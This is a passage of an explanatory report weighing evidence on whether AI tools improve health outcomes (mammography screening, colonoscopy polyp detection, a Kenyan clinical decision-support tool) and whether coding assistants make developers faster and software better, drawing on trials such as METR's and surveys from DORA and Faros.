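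Interval cancers are themselves a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, which were not among the trial's planned outcomes. The result is still strong for a hospital short of radiologists, because AI removed nearly half the reading work and the trial ruled out a large rise in interval cancers. Gommers told AJMC that the freed time "might shorten the waiting times for patients", but no one has yet measured those waiting times.

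### Colonoscopy: do more polyps found mean fewer cancers?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible polyps on the screen as the doctor looks. Researchers usually judge the software by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

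In *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a European panel (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues) considered a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. None of the trials measured whether fewer patients developed bowel cancer or died of it.

Adenoma detection is used as a surrogate because patients of doctors who find few adenomas are more likely to get cancer later. But this correlation comes from comparing doctors, and those who find many adenomas may also be more patient and better at removing them completely. Software that points out polyps doesn't provide those qualities. The extra adenomas found with AI are also mostly small, and it is uncertain whether AI finds significantly more of the large ones, which are the most likely to become cancer.

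The panel had a computer simulation instead of cancer data. It predicted 71 cancers per 10,000 patients over ten years with AI and 82 without, and 13 deaths instead of 15. The estimate of 11 fewer cancers had an uncertainty range from 35 fewer to 17 more. More importantly, the model assumes a link between detection rates and cancer taken from observational data, so its results can't count as evidence for that link, which a trial would have to test.

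AI also places a burden on patients. In the model, 635 more people per 10,000 needed follow-up colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer avoided.

By the formula used earlier for medication errors, a direct test would need about 98,000 patients in each arm, followed for ten years, to detect a fall from 82 to 71 cancers per 10,000. Researchers have therefore kept using the surrogate. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, June 2026), a review of 52 studies, still used the adenoma detection rate and diagnostic accuracy as key outcomes.

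Guideline panels disagreed about how to act on this evidence. The European panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour of AI. A panel convened for the medical journal The BMJ had supplied the European panel's evidence but recommended against routine use in its own guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025). Federal Practitioner reports that an American panel working with the same initiative made no recommendation because certainty about several long-term outcomes was very low.

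The panels disagreed mostly about values. According to the European statement, supporters gave more weight to a possible reduction in cancer, while opponents gave more weight to the extra procedures, anxiety and overdiagnosis. Better evidence on cancer would narrow the disagreement, but another trial of detection rates would not.

### Kenya: fewer errors, but are patients better off?

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

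*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The researchers came from Penda, OpenAI and the county government, and OpenAI paid for the study. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Based on the paper's other figures, that is a drop from about 35% of visits to 29% for diagnostic errors, and from about 57% to 49% for treatment errors.

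Counting clinical errors comes much closer to measuring health than counting minutes does, but the raters saw only the records. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write fuller notes, so some visits may have looked better only because the clinician wrote more down. Also, when two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients responded.

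The calls also showed that patients whom the raters judged to have received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were satisfied when they got the medicine they thought they needed. A clinic that judged itself by how few patients went elsewhere could therefore reward inappropriate prescribing.

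A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026), used patients' health as its primary outcome. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care or a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing the clinician's group.

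Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic saw 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the patients in the other group. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a clear benefit.

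Proxies improved again in a review of 2,000 records, where reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis appropriate (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan appropriate (1.71) when the clinician had AI Consult. But Agweyu and colleagues found no difference in correct antibiotic use, or in how often clinicians diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) has the improved decisions in its title and the lack of a significant change for patients in its first sentence.

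Reviewers considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of 1,000 red alerts, but clinicians followed it completely in only 19.5% and partly in another 57%.

Most patients in primary care also recover even if the clinician makes a mistake. Raters in the first study found treatment errors in about half of visits, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the second study. Few of those errors can have caused a failure within two weeks.

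Even if errors caused every failure and the tool prevented 13% of them, the failure rate would fall only from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that difference would take about 45,000 patients per arm, or 67,000 with the trial's allowance for clustering. Agweyu and colleagues had planned their trial to detect the failure rate halving. Their result makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but the modest benefit that the error rates suggest is still possible.

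A rare benefit would be even harder to detect. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect. She says she would have missed it on any other day. A few cases like this could justify a tool that costs about four US cents per patient to run. But a trial of this size could also miss a few cases of serious harm.

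### What would link minutes saved to health?

For an AI scribe, the surrogate is time saved on notes, and the target outcome might be late diagnoses or avoidable hospital admissions. No one has yet established that scribes change these outcomes.

It isn't clear that saving time and giving better care go together. In Penda's first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, but clinicians who had it made fewer errors. Judged by visit length alone, AI Consult would have looked like a failure. In Sweden, AI reduced the reading work and radiologists found more cancers. How saved time affects care depends on which work clinicians stop doing and what replaces it.

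Saved minutes are also unlikely to meet Prentice's fourth condition, because errors in a scribe's notes can harm patients however much time it saves.

To establish a link, researchers would first have to specify how the time is used. If a clinic uses it for extra appointments, researchers could measure whether patients wait less and whether earlier treatment improves their health. If clinicians spend it on longer conversations, researchers could check for missed diagnoses. If clinicians go home earlier, researchers could study whether rested clinicians make fewer mistakes. Evidence for one use wouldn't justify the others, because a clinic can't spend the same minute on all of them.

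They would then need randomised comparisons at several health systems, each recording the time saved and the same health outcome, to fit the line described above. If the systems that saved more time also had larger improvements in health, time saved would start to qualify as a surrogate. The intercept would matter as much as the slope, because it estimates a scribe's effect on patients' health when it saves no time. A negative intercept would suggest that the notes themselves do harm.

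This would be a big undertaking, and with savings as small as those measured so far, it may be practical only for common outcomes. A hospital that wants the saved time for its staff can more easily follow the Swedish example by counting that time as the benefit and testing whether patients' care gets worse by more than a margin agreed in advance.

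## Do coding assistants make developers faster?

Coding assistants, the AI tools that write or change software, now make many developers faster, but no trial has reliably measured by how much. In the best-known trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. That trial tested tools from early 2025, and its result does not describe the tools developers use today. It also found that the developers believed AI had saved them time even after it had slowed them down, and that finding is still relevant.

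Speed should be easier to study in software than health is in medicine. A programming task often takes hours rather than years, and it has a clear end, when other developers accept the change. But it is hard to compare work done with AI to work done without it, because developers rarely do the same task twice, and a growing number refuse to do half their work without AI.

### Early experiments with Copilot

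In 2023 Sida Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server, a program that answers requests from browsers, in JavaScript. Those randomly assigned GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, took 55.8% less time than those without it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a re-analysis of studies of AI and working time, gives the 95% confidence interval as 21% to 89%. The saving was probably large, but the experiment did not measure it precisely.

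The figure is also easy to misread. A developer who needs 55.8% less time works 2.26 times as fast (1 divided by 0.442), which is a 126% increase in speed. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) calls the result a 55.8% increase in productivity, less than half the actual increase.

Writing a web server is a favourable test for AI. Programmers have written thousands of web servers, so the model's training data probably included many similar programs. The developers also didn't need to understand any existing code, whereas most professional work means changing a large program that other people wrote.

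Field trials in companies dealt with that objection by studying people's ordinary work. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company, in which access to an assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The gain was mostly among junior developers, while senior developers who already knew the code gained little or nothing.

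Those trials counted tasks, and an assistant can raise the count without anyone getting more done. Developers submit work as pull requests, packages of changes for colleagues to review, and splitting one pull request into two doubles the count. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the assistant may change how people divide their work. Nobody has shown that this happened at the three companies, but a count of finished tasks can't rule it out.

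### The 2025 trial that found a slowdown

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, designed a trial to avoid both problems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to do a total of 246 real tasks on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new work. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

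Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. AI was allowed for 136 tasks and forbidden for 110. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers had defined each task before it was assigned, longer code or smaller tasks could not inflate the measured benefit of AI.

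The trial measured the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

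Developers also reported their own working times, but there is more reason to trust these than their estimates of the time AI saved. A developer can note when a task starts and stops, and METR had screen recordings of much of the work. Estimating a saving means comparing the task with a version of it that never took place. The developers were quite good at judging which tasks would be long (the correlation between forecast and actual time was about 0.6 both with and without AI), but they were wrong about how AI would change the time taken.

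The recordings suggest one reason for the mistake. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the assistant, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were also idle a little more. Some said the work took less effort, which could easily feel like less time. Doctors in the UCLA trial similarly found their work easier with a scribe that saved them no detectable time. METR has no direct evidence for this explanation of the gap.

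Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they presumably kept using it where it didn't help.
- They already knew the code very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The assistant was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote.
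- The assistant lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

They call this analysis speculative, since 16 developers are too few to separate five causes. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Both findings are evidence against another popular explanation, that the developers lacked practice with the tool.

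Four of the five causes depend on the project, the developer's knowledge of it or the quality of the model. They would matter less to someone starting a small new program or working on unfamiliar code. Becker and colleagues say that AI may well have saved such developers time even in early 2025. The study that found the slowdown tested experts working on code they knew, with the models of spring 2025.

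### How solid is the 19%?

The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the data fit either a trivial slowdown or a large one. The interval is wide partly because the 246 tasks came from only 16 developers, the same clustering problem that scribe trials have with patients and doctors. Lijo calculates that a trial with this much noise can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more.

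In October 2026 Lijo reproduced METR's result from its published data, then tried a method better suited to so few developers. The new interval was −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes zero, so the slowdown is less certain than its fame suggests. The evidence against a large saving is much stronger, because neither interval comes close to the 20% saving the developers believed they had made.

Lijo also showed that the same data give a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the kind of average. METR used a regression on the logarithm of time, which compares geometric means. This gives every task's percentage change equal weight. A manager who wants to know how many hours the team spent would compare total hours instead.

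AI can increase the total time developers spend on tasks without changing the geometric mean. In an invented example, two tasks take two hours each without AI. With AI, one takes one hour and the other takes four. The geometric mean is still two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so AI appears to make no difference, but the total has risen from four hours to five, or by 25%.

Something similar happened in METR's data, where times varied more with AI than without it. If the logarithm of time follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the ordinary average is

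average time = exp(μ + σ²/2)

so more variation raises the average even if μ stays the same. Lijo measured a σ of 0.66 with AI and 0.60 without. That difference alone multiplies the ratio by exp((0.66² − 0.60²)/2), or about 1.04, and turns a slowdown of 19% into one of about 23%. Neither average is wrong, but a headline should say which one it uses. A third figure, 34%, comes from dividing the raw averages. It is the least useful, because the tasks in the AI group happened to be somewhat longer to begin with.

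An average is also a poor guide to individual tasks. Developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. A developer who remembers AI saving an afternoon on one task may therefore be right about that task.

### Developers who would not work without AI

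METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. By then many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and warns readers not to rely on them.

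| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's saving is established. The evidence that something changed between the trials is stronger. Based on the published intervals, the change from 19% more time to 18% less is a little over twice its standard error, which chance alone would not often produce. This calculation is rough because it compares ten developers with the original sixteen and treats the two trials as independent.

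The larger problem is that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

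If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of five tasks and nine hours on each of the other five, so it halves the total time. If the developer submits only the first five tasks, the measured saving will be 10%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were mostly long ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was, and the study would further underestimate the time AI saved.

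This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial is a reason to doubt that. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a re-analysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found a time saving of 6% across the whole second trial. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The forecasts therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, although TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger contrast and did not estimate the uncertainty.

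TFD also guesses at the effect of the missing tasks and developers. If half of all tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled those with the largest savings in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD presents this as an exercise with deliberately generous assumptions, so the 20% is not a measured result.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the effect for these developers. That seems right on balance, though some developers said they now chose tasks that suited AI. A large time saving on those tasks would overstate how much AI speeds up the work they would have done without it.

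Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks took, because developers often turn to something else while an agent works. Suppose two tasks take an hour each by hand. A developer with two agents starts both, switches between them, and finishes both after 80 minutes, saving 40 minutes, or a third of the time. But if the developer logs each task from start to finish, the log adds up to 160 minutes, a third more than the 120 minutes the tasks would take by hand. To log the time correctly, the developer would have to note every switch of attention, which some told METR they found hard.

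### What the rewrites of 2026 show

Some of the clearest evidence that current tools save time comes from projects without a control group. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days from start to merge, with one engineer supervising about 64 copies of Claude at a time. One copy wrote each piece of code and at least two others checked it for faults. At list prices, the model use before the merge would have cost about $165,000.

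Sumner thinks the same job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. This is a guess, and he has an interest in the answer, since he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. Three engineers work roughly 750 days a year between them, so even if Sumner overestimated tenfold, the job would have taken 75 days of work by hand, nearly seven times as long as the 11 days it took. Seeing a difference this large doesn't require the kind of careful trial needed to tell a 4% saving from none.

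The rewrite does not show that AI speeds up ordinary programming to the same degree. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and more than a million automatic checks could test whether it did. Few tasks are so well defined. The 11 days also leave out later work, including 11 rounds of security review and repairs to 19 known faults that the translation had introduced. In July, the new version was still available only as a preview.

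Sumner adds that without AI, his team would have kept fixing bugs one at a time instead of doing the rewrite. So AI gave Bun a rewrite that it could not otherwise have had, but it did not save Bun three years of salaries.

GitHub took much longer over a project of similar size. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes how the company moved the software behind its coding agent to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Like Sumner, he says that such a rewrite would have been impractical before agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, and people reviewed the code.

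Bun's new version had about 780,000 lines when Sumner wrote, so the two projects produced similar amounts of code, one in 11 days and the other in about 100. The teams used different tools and methods. Sumner translated everything at once, while GitHub replaced its software piece by piece and kept releasing new versions. How long a project takes evidently depends on much more than how fast an agent can write code. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that the headlines credited GitHub's rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 worth of tokens, which leaves out the reviewers.

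### Estimating the time that work would have taken

Rewrites are exceptional, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at everyday work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, whose code is public. It collected 7,524 pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 and had three AI models estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. It then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

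In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of those days contained more than 24 hours' worth of manual work by this estimate. The share was 2% a year earlier, but that was only two days out of 101. The third quarter of 2025 is a better baseline, with 0.7% of 422 days. The rise since then is too large to be explained by small samples.

The hours are much less certain. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also regards the figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler. The 8% describes the busiest days, and on about three-quarters of days the contributors produced less than 12 hours' worth of work. The data suggest that AI is speeding up these engineers more than it did in 2025, but they don't show how much time it typically saves.

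Counts of code exaggerate the speedup even more. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from standard economic assumptions that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive. That figure is far below eight, and it depends on the economic model.

Self-reported savings are still large. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a November case study, technical users of coding agents reported a median saving of nine hours in the previous week, more than a fifth of a 40-hour week. They may be right, since the tools are far better than those of early 2025. But they were estimating the same kind of saving that METR's developers had misjudged by about 40 percentage points, and they described much of their AI use as work outside their usual tasks or work they would otherwise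 have put off. The nine hours also exclude time spent dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material. In addition, 18% mentioned the effort of verifying the output, which sometimes took more time than the AI had saved.

### Comparing one AI with another

METR's newest trial avoids the shortage of people willing to work without AI by giving every participant an AI model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, Bravansky and Mahamud asked all participants to make the same AI training script run faster. They randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, or the older Opus 4.6.

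Each person had eight hours of active working time, and the researchers tracked how fast the script became. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. Because everybody did the same task, nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI. Counting only active human time also excludes the hours when an agent works alone.

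This was a small test of a method on a single task, and a script's running time is unusually easy to measure and improve. No one worked by hand, so the result also doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. Fable 5's total gain is larger than 1.8 times if Opus 4.6 already made people faster at this job, and smaller if it slowed them down. Still, a software company in late 2026 is more likely to be choosing between two models than deciding whether to use AI at all, and this kind of trial can help it choose.

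## Does more code, written sooner, mean better software?

More code doesn't reliably mean better software. Teams that use AI heavily seem to finish more work than they used to, but the largest studies also link AI use to more failures after release. It isn't clear that AI writes worse code than people do. In the one large experiment where other developers later modified the code, they found AI-assisted code no harder to work with. Part of the problem may be the amount of code that other people now have to check.

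### From written code to working software

When a developer finishes a change, colleagues review it and automatic tests check it. If it passes, someone merges it into the main code and the team deploys it, releasing the new version to users. An error that gets past review and testing is called an escaped defect. It may bring the service down within minutes, forcing the team to restore the old version or rush out a repair, or it may go unnoticed for months. Other developers also have to read and alter the code for as long as anyone uses the program.

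When AI speeds up the writing, the wait for review can grow out of proportion. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per day and reviewers can handle μ per day. The average time from submission to approval is then

time in review = 1 / (μ − λ) days

If reviewers can handle ten changes a day and eight arrive, each takes half a day on average. If 9.5 arrive, each takes two days, so 19% more changes make the average change take four times as long. At ten or more a day, the queue keeps growing unless reviewers read less carefully or developers merge without review. Real teams' work is less random than the model assumes, and AI can also review code, which increases the number of changes a team can handle. But the model shows how a modest increase in output can cause a large delay.

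DORA, part of Google Cloud, uses two measures to track what happens after code is written. Throughput combines how often a team deploys, how long a change takes to reach users and how quickly the team recovers from a failed deployment. Instability combines the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned and follow an incident.

### What developers told DORA

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Respondents who had adopted AI more extensively reported higher throughput and more instability. They rated their own effectiveness, their code and their products more highly, but reported about the same level of burnout.

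All the differences are modest, at most about 0.2 standard deviations. The largest is in people's sense of their own effectiveness, and the second largest is in instability.

In 2024, DORA had estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% more instability. By 2025, only the throughput result had reversed. DORA suggests that people and tools had adapted, but says it can't tell from its survey why stability hadn't improved too. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second."

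DORA found no evidence that unstable delivery was less damaging where people used more AI. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing a defence of faster, less stable delivery, which is that a team working at high speed can also fix its failures quickly, so they do less harm.

Teams can deliver quickly without high instability, though. DORA sorted its respondents into seven groups, and the two best, about 40% of the sample, combined above-average throughput with low instability.

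The survey compares different people at a single moment, so it can't show that AI caused any of these differences. Its measure of adoption also combines how much people rely on AI, how readily they turn to it and how much they trust its output. A developer who thinks the team's code is good will probably trust the AI that helped write it, so the link between adoption and code quality is partly built into the measure. The same bias should make heavy users report less instability, but they reported more, which makes that result more credible.

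DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) uses its 2025 survey results to build a calculator for the financial return on AI. In its worked example, deployments rise from 50 to 56 a year and the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%, which increases failures from 2.5 to about 3.4 a year. The 6% is an assumption that readers are meant to replace with their own figure, not a finding.

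DORA also describes the extra instability as part of a temporary dip that teams go through before the benefits arrive. That may be right, but the 2024 and 2025 surveys both found more instability, and neither followed the same teams to see whether it later fell.

DORA infers that developers gain more time from AI than they lose to unstable software, because AI had a larger effect on individual effectiveness than on instability. This doesn't follow, because both effects are measured in standard deviations. The hours gained when developers feel one standard deviation more effective have no fixed relation to the hours lost when failed deployments rise by one standard deviation.

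### What Faros counted

*AI Coding Tools Took Off. Engineering Performance Didn't* presents Faros' 2025 study of about 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. With AI, developers finished 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but company-wide measures stayed flat. Faros sells software that tracks engineers' work through systems such as code repositories and incident logs, so it has an interest in showing companies that they need better tracking.

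Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* sets those results beside a larger study from 2026:

| Change as AI use rose | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +21% | +34% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16% |
| Size of a pull request | +154% | +51% |
| Median time in review | +91% | +441% |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |

In the 2025 study, developers merged about twice as many pull requests, and each was about two and a half times as large. They therefore changed roughly five times as much code (1.98 × 2.54) but finished 21% more tasks. The estimate is rough because averages taken over many companies don't multiply exactly, but it shows that the amount of code can grow much more than the number of finished tasks.

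The same arithmetic is more favorable to AI on bugs. If each developer had 9% more bugs and finished 21% more tasks, bugs per task fell by about 10%. In the 2026 study, bugs per task rose by about 15%, which is a real deterioration if the figures are right, but much less alarming than 54%.

The 2026 study covers 22,000 developers over two years and compares each organisation's period of lowest AI use with its period of highest use. Company-level delivery is no longer flat. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that developers completed 66% more epics, the large pieces of work that make up a product plan. Pull requests that neither a person nor a machine reviewed rose by 31%.

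Faros's most striking figure is a 242.7% rise in production incidents per merged pull request. Its heading calls this a tripled "probability" of an incident, but the text below explains that the figure is a ratio, not a probability. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the others. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests per developer by 16.2%, which would mean about 36% more incidents per pull request if the number of developers stayed the same. Faros may have averaged the percentage changes of many companies, in which case a few that started with almost no incidents could account for most of the increase.

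Code churn, the number of lines deleted for each line added, rose by 861%. Developers may be throwing away poor AI code soon after merging it. They may also be using AI to clean up old, neglected code, which would be an improvement. Faros accepts both explanations and advises companies to check how old the deleted lines are.

These are correlations too, and Faros' *Lab vs. Reality* describes the 2025 work as an attempt to find correlations. In most companies, AI use is highest in the most recent period, so anything else that changed over the two years, such as layoffs, more customers or better recording of incidents, will look like an effect of AI. For example, Faros lists the 66% rise in epics as a finding about AI and, elsewhere on the same page, as an improvement customers have seen from using Faros.

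### Why the survey and the logs disagreed

In 2025, DORA found that AI was associated with higher throughput, while Faros found no change at company level. Faros explains such differences by saying that surveys record how developers feel and logs record what they produce. That explanation is too simple here because DORA didn't need its respondents to estimate how much time AI had saved them, which METR's developers got wrong. DORA could ask respondents how often they deployed, ask separately about AI, and compare the answers.

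The survey's main weakness in measuring speed is its broad answer categories. About 32% of respondents said a change took between a day and a week to reach users, and a team that cut that time from six days to two would give the same answer before and after.

The two studies also differed in scope. DORA asked people about the main application they worked on, while Faros looked at whole companies, where a fast team may still have to wait for a slow one. A small improvement in some applications could easily disappear in company totals, so the modest gain in DORA's survey is compatible with the lack of a visible gain in Faros's logs. By 2026, Faros was also reporting higher throughput.

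DORA and Faros disagree about which companies are at risk. DORA calls AI an amplifier that helps well-run organisations and makes the problems of others worse. The foreword to its report describes Adidas, where teams that could release independently saw gains of 20% to 30% in measures such as commits and pull requests, while teams tied to a central business system gained little or nothing. Faros found that bugs and incidents rose as much at companies with strong engineering practices as at other companies. Both could be right, since good practices may help a team release more without making each change safer.

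More recent logs suggest that some of the damage is being repaired. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) summarises more than 22 million automatic runs in August 2026, using data from CircleCI, which sells software for building and testing code automatically. The main versions of programs were passing their checks more often, after a five-year low, and developers were fixing broken ones sooner. But unfinished work had grown, with 40% more activity on the separate copies of code where developers build new features, and most teams were not delivering faster.

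Few companies can tell which of these patterns applies to them. In a survey of 554 developers and engineering leaders, 84% said AI made them more productive but only 20% could measure the gain, according to *Your agents write more code. What happened to your DORA metrics?* (2026) from GitKraken, which sells a tool for measuring such gains.

### Is AI-assisted code harder to maintain?

If AI produced code that only looked good, the next developer to change it would have trouble. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and developed it further without AI. They didn't know the code, so the time they took is a reasonable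 measure of how easy it was to understand and change.

Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the second group took or in the quality of the code they wrote. Their analysis suggests that any advantage of AI-assisted code was small. Code from habitual AI users may have led to slightly higher scores on CodeHealth, a 1-to-10 measure that falls when a file contains patterns known to make code hard to follow. The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, but the team registered its plan in advance and the timing results don't depend on the score.

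This is good evidence against the idea that code written with AI is always a mess. But it covers only one feature in one program and the assistants of late 2024, which suggested code for a developer to accept or change. Agents now write whole features with much less supervision. The second group also had to work without AI, whereas a maintainer in 2026 would probably use it.

Borg and colleagues also describe a six-week experiment with about 100 engineers at ANZ Bank. Those with GitHub Copilot finished programming exercises 42.3% faster, and their code had fewer bugs. The exercises were short algorithmic tasks, so the code had little chance to develop the problems that build up in a large program.

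A longer study of real projects, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable. It compared open-source projects that had adopted the AI editor Cursor with similar projects that hadn't. The adopters added far more code at first, but the gain faded after about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and both stayed high. The study linked these increases to slower development later.

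Bigger programs tend to have more warnings and more complexity, so the extra code may account for part of the rise. The projects' developers also chose to adopt Cursor, perhaps because they were about to start something ambitious. Still, the result is compatible with the experiment by Borg and colleagues, because a project that adds features much faster can become harder to manage even if each AI-assisted feature is as easy to work with as any other. Borg and colleagues list excess code as a topic for later research.

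### What developers learn while using AI

They also name "cognitive debt", the understanding developers lose when they hand more of the thinking to an assistant. A company with clean code can still be in trouble if the code fails and nobody on the team knows how it works.

In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic tested part of this question in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They had 52 mostly junior developers learn Trio, a Python programming library that none of them knew. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. All of them then took a test, without AI, on what they had just done.

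The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people need most if their job is to check what an AI has written. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. So on this task, developers who used AI learned less and didn't clearly save time. Anthropic sells a coding assistant and had no commercial reason to want this result.

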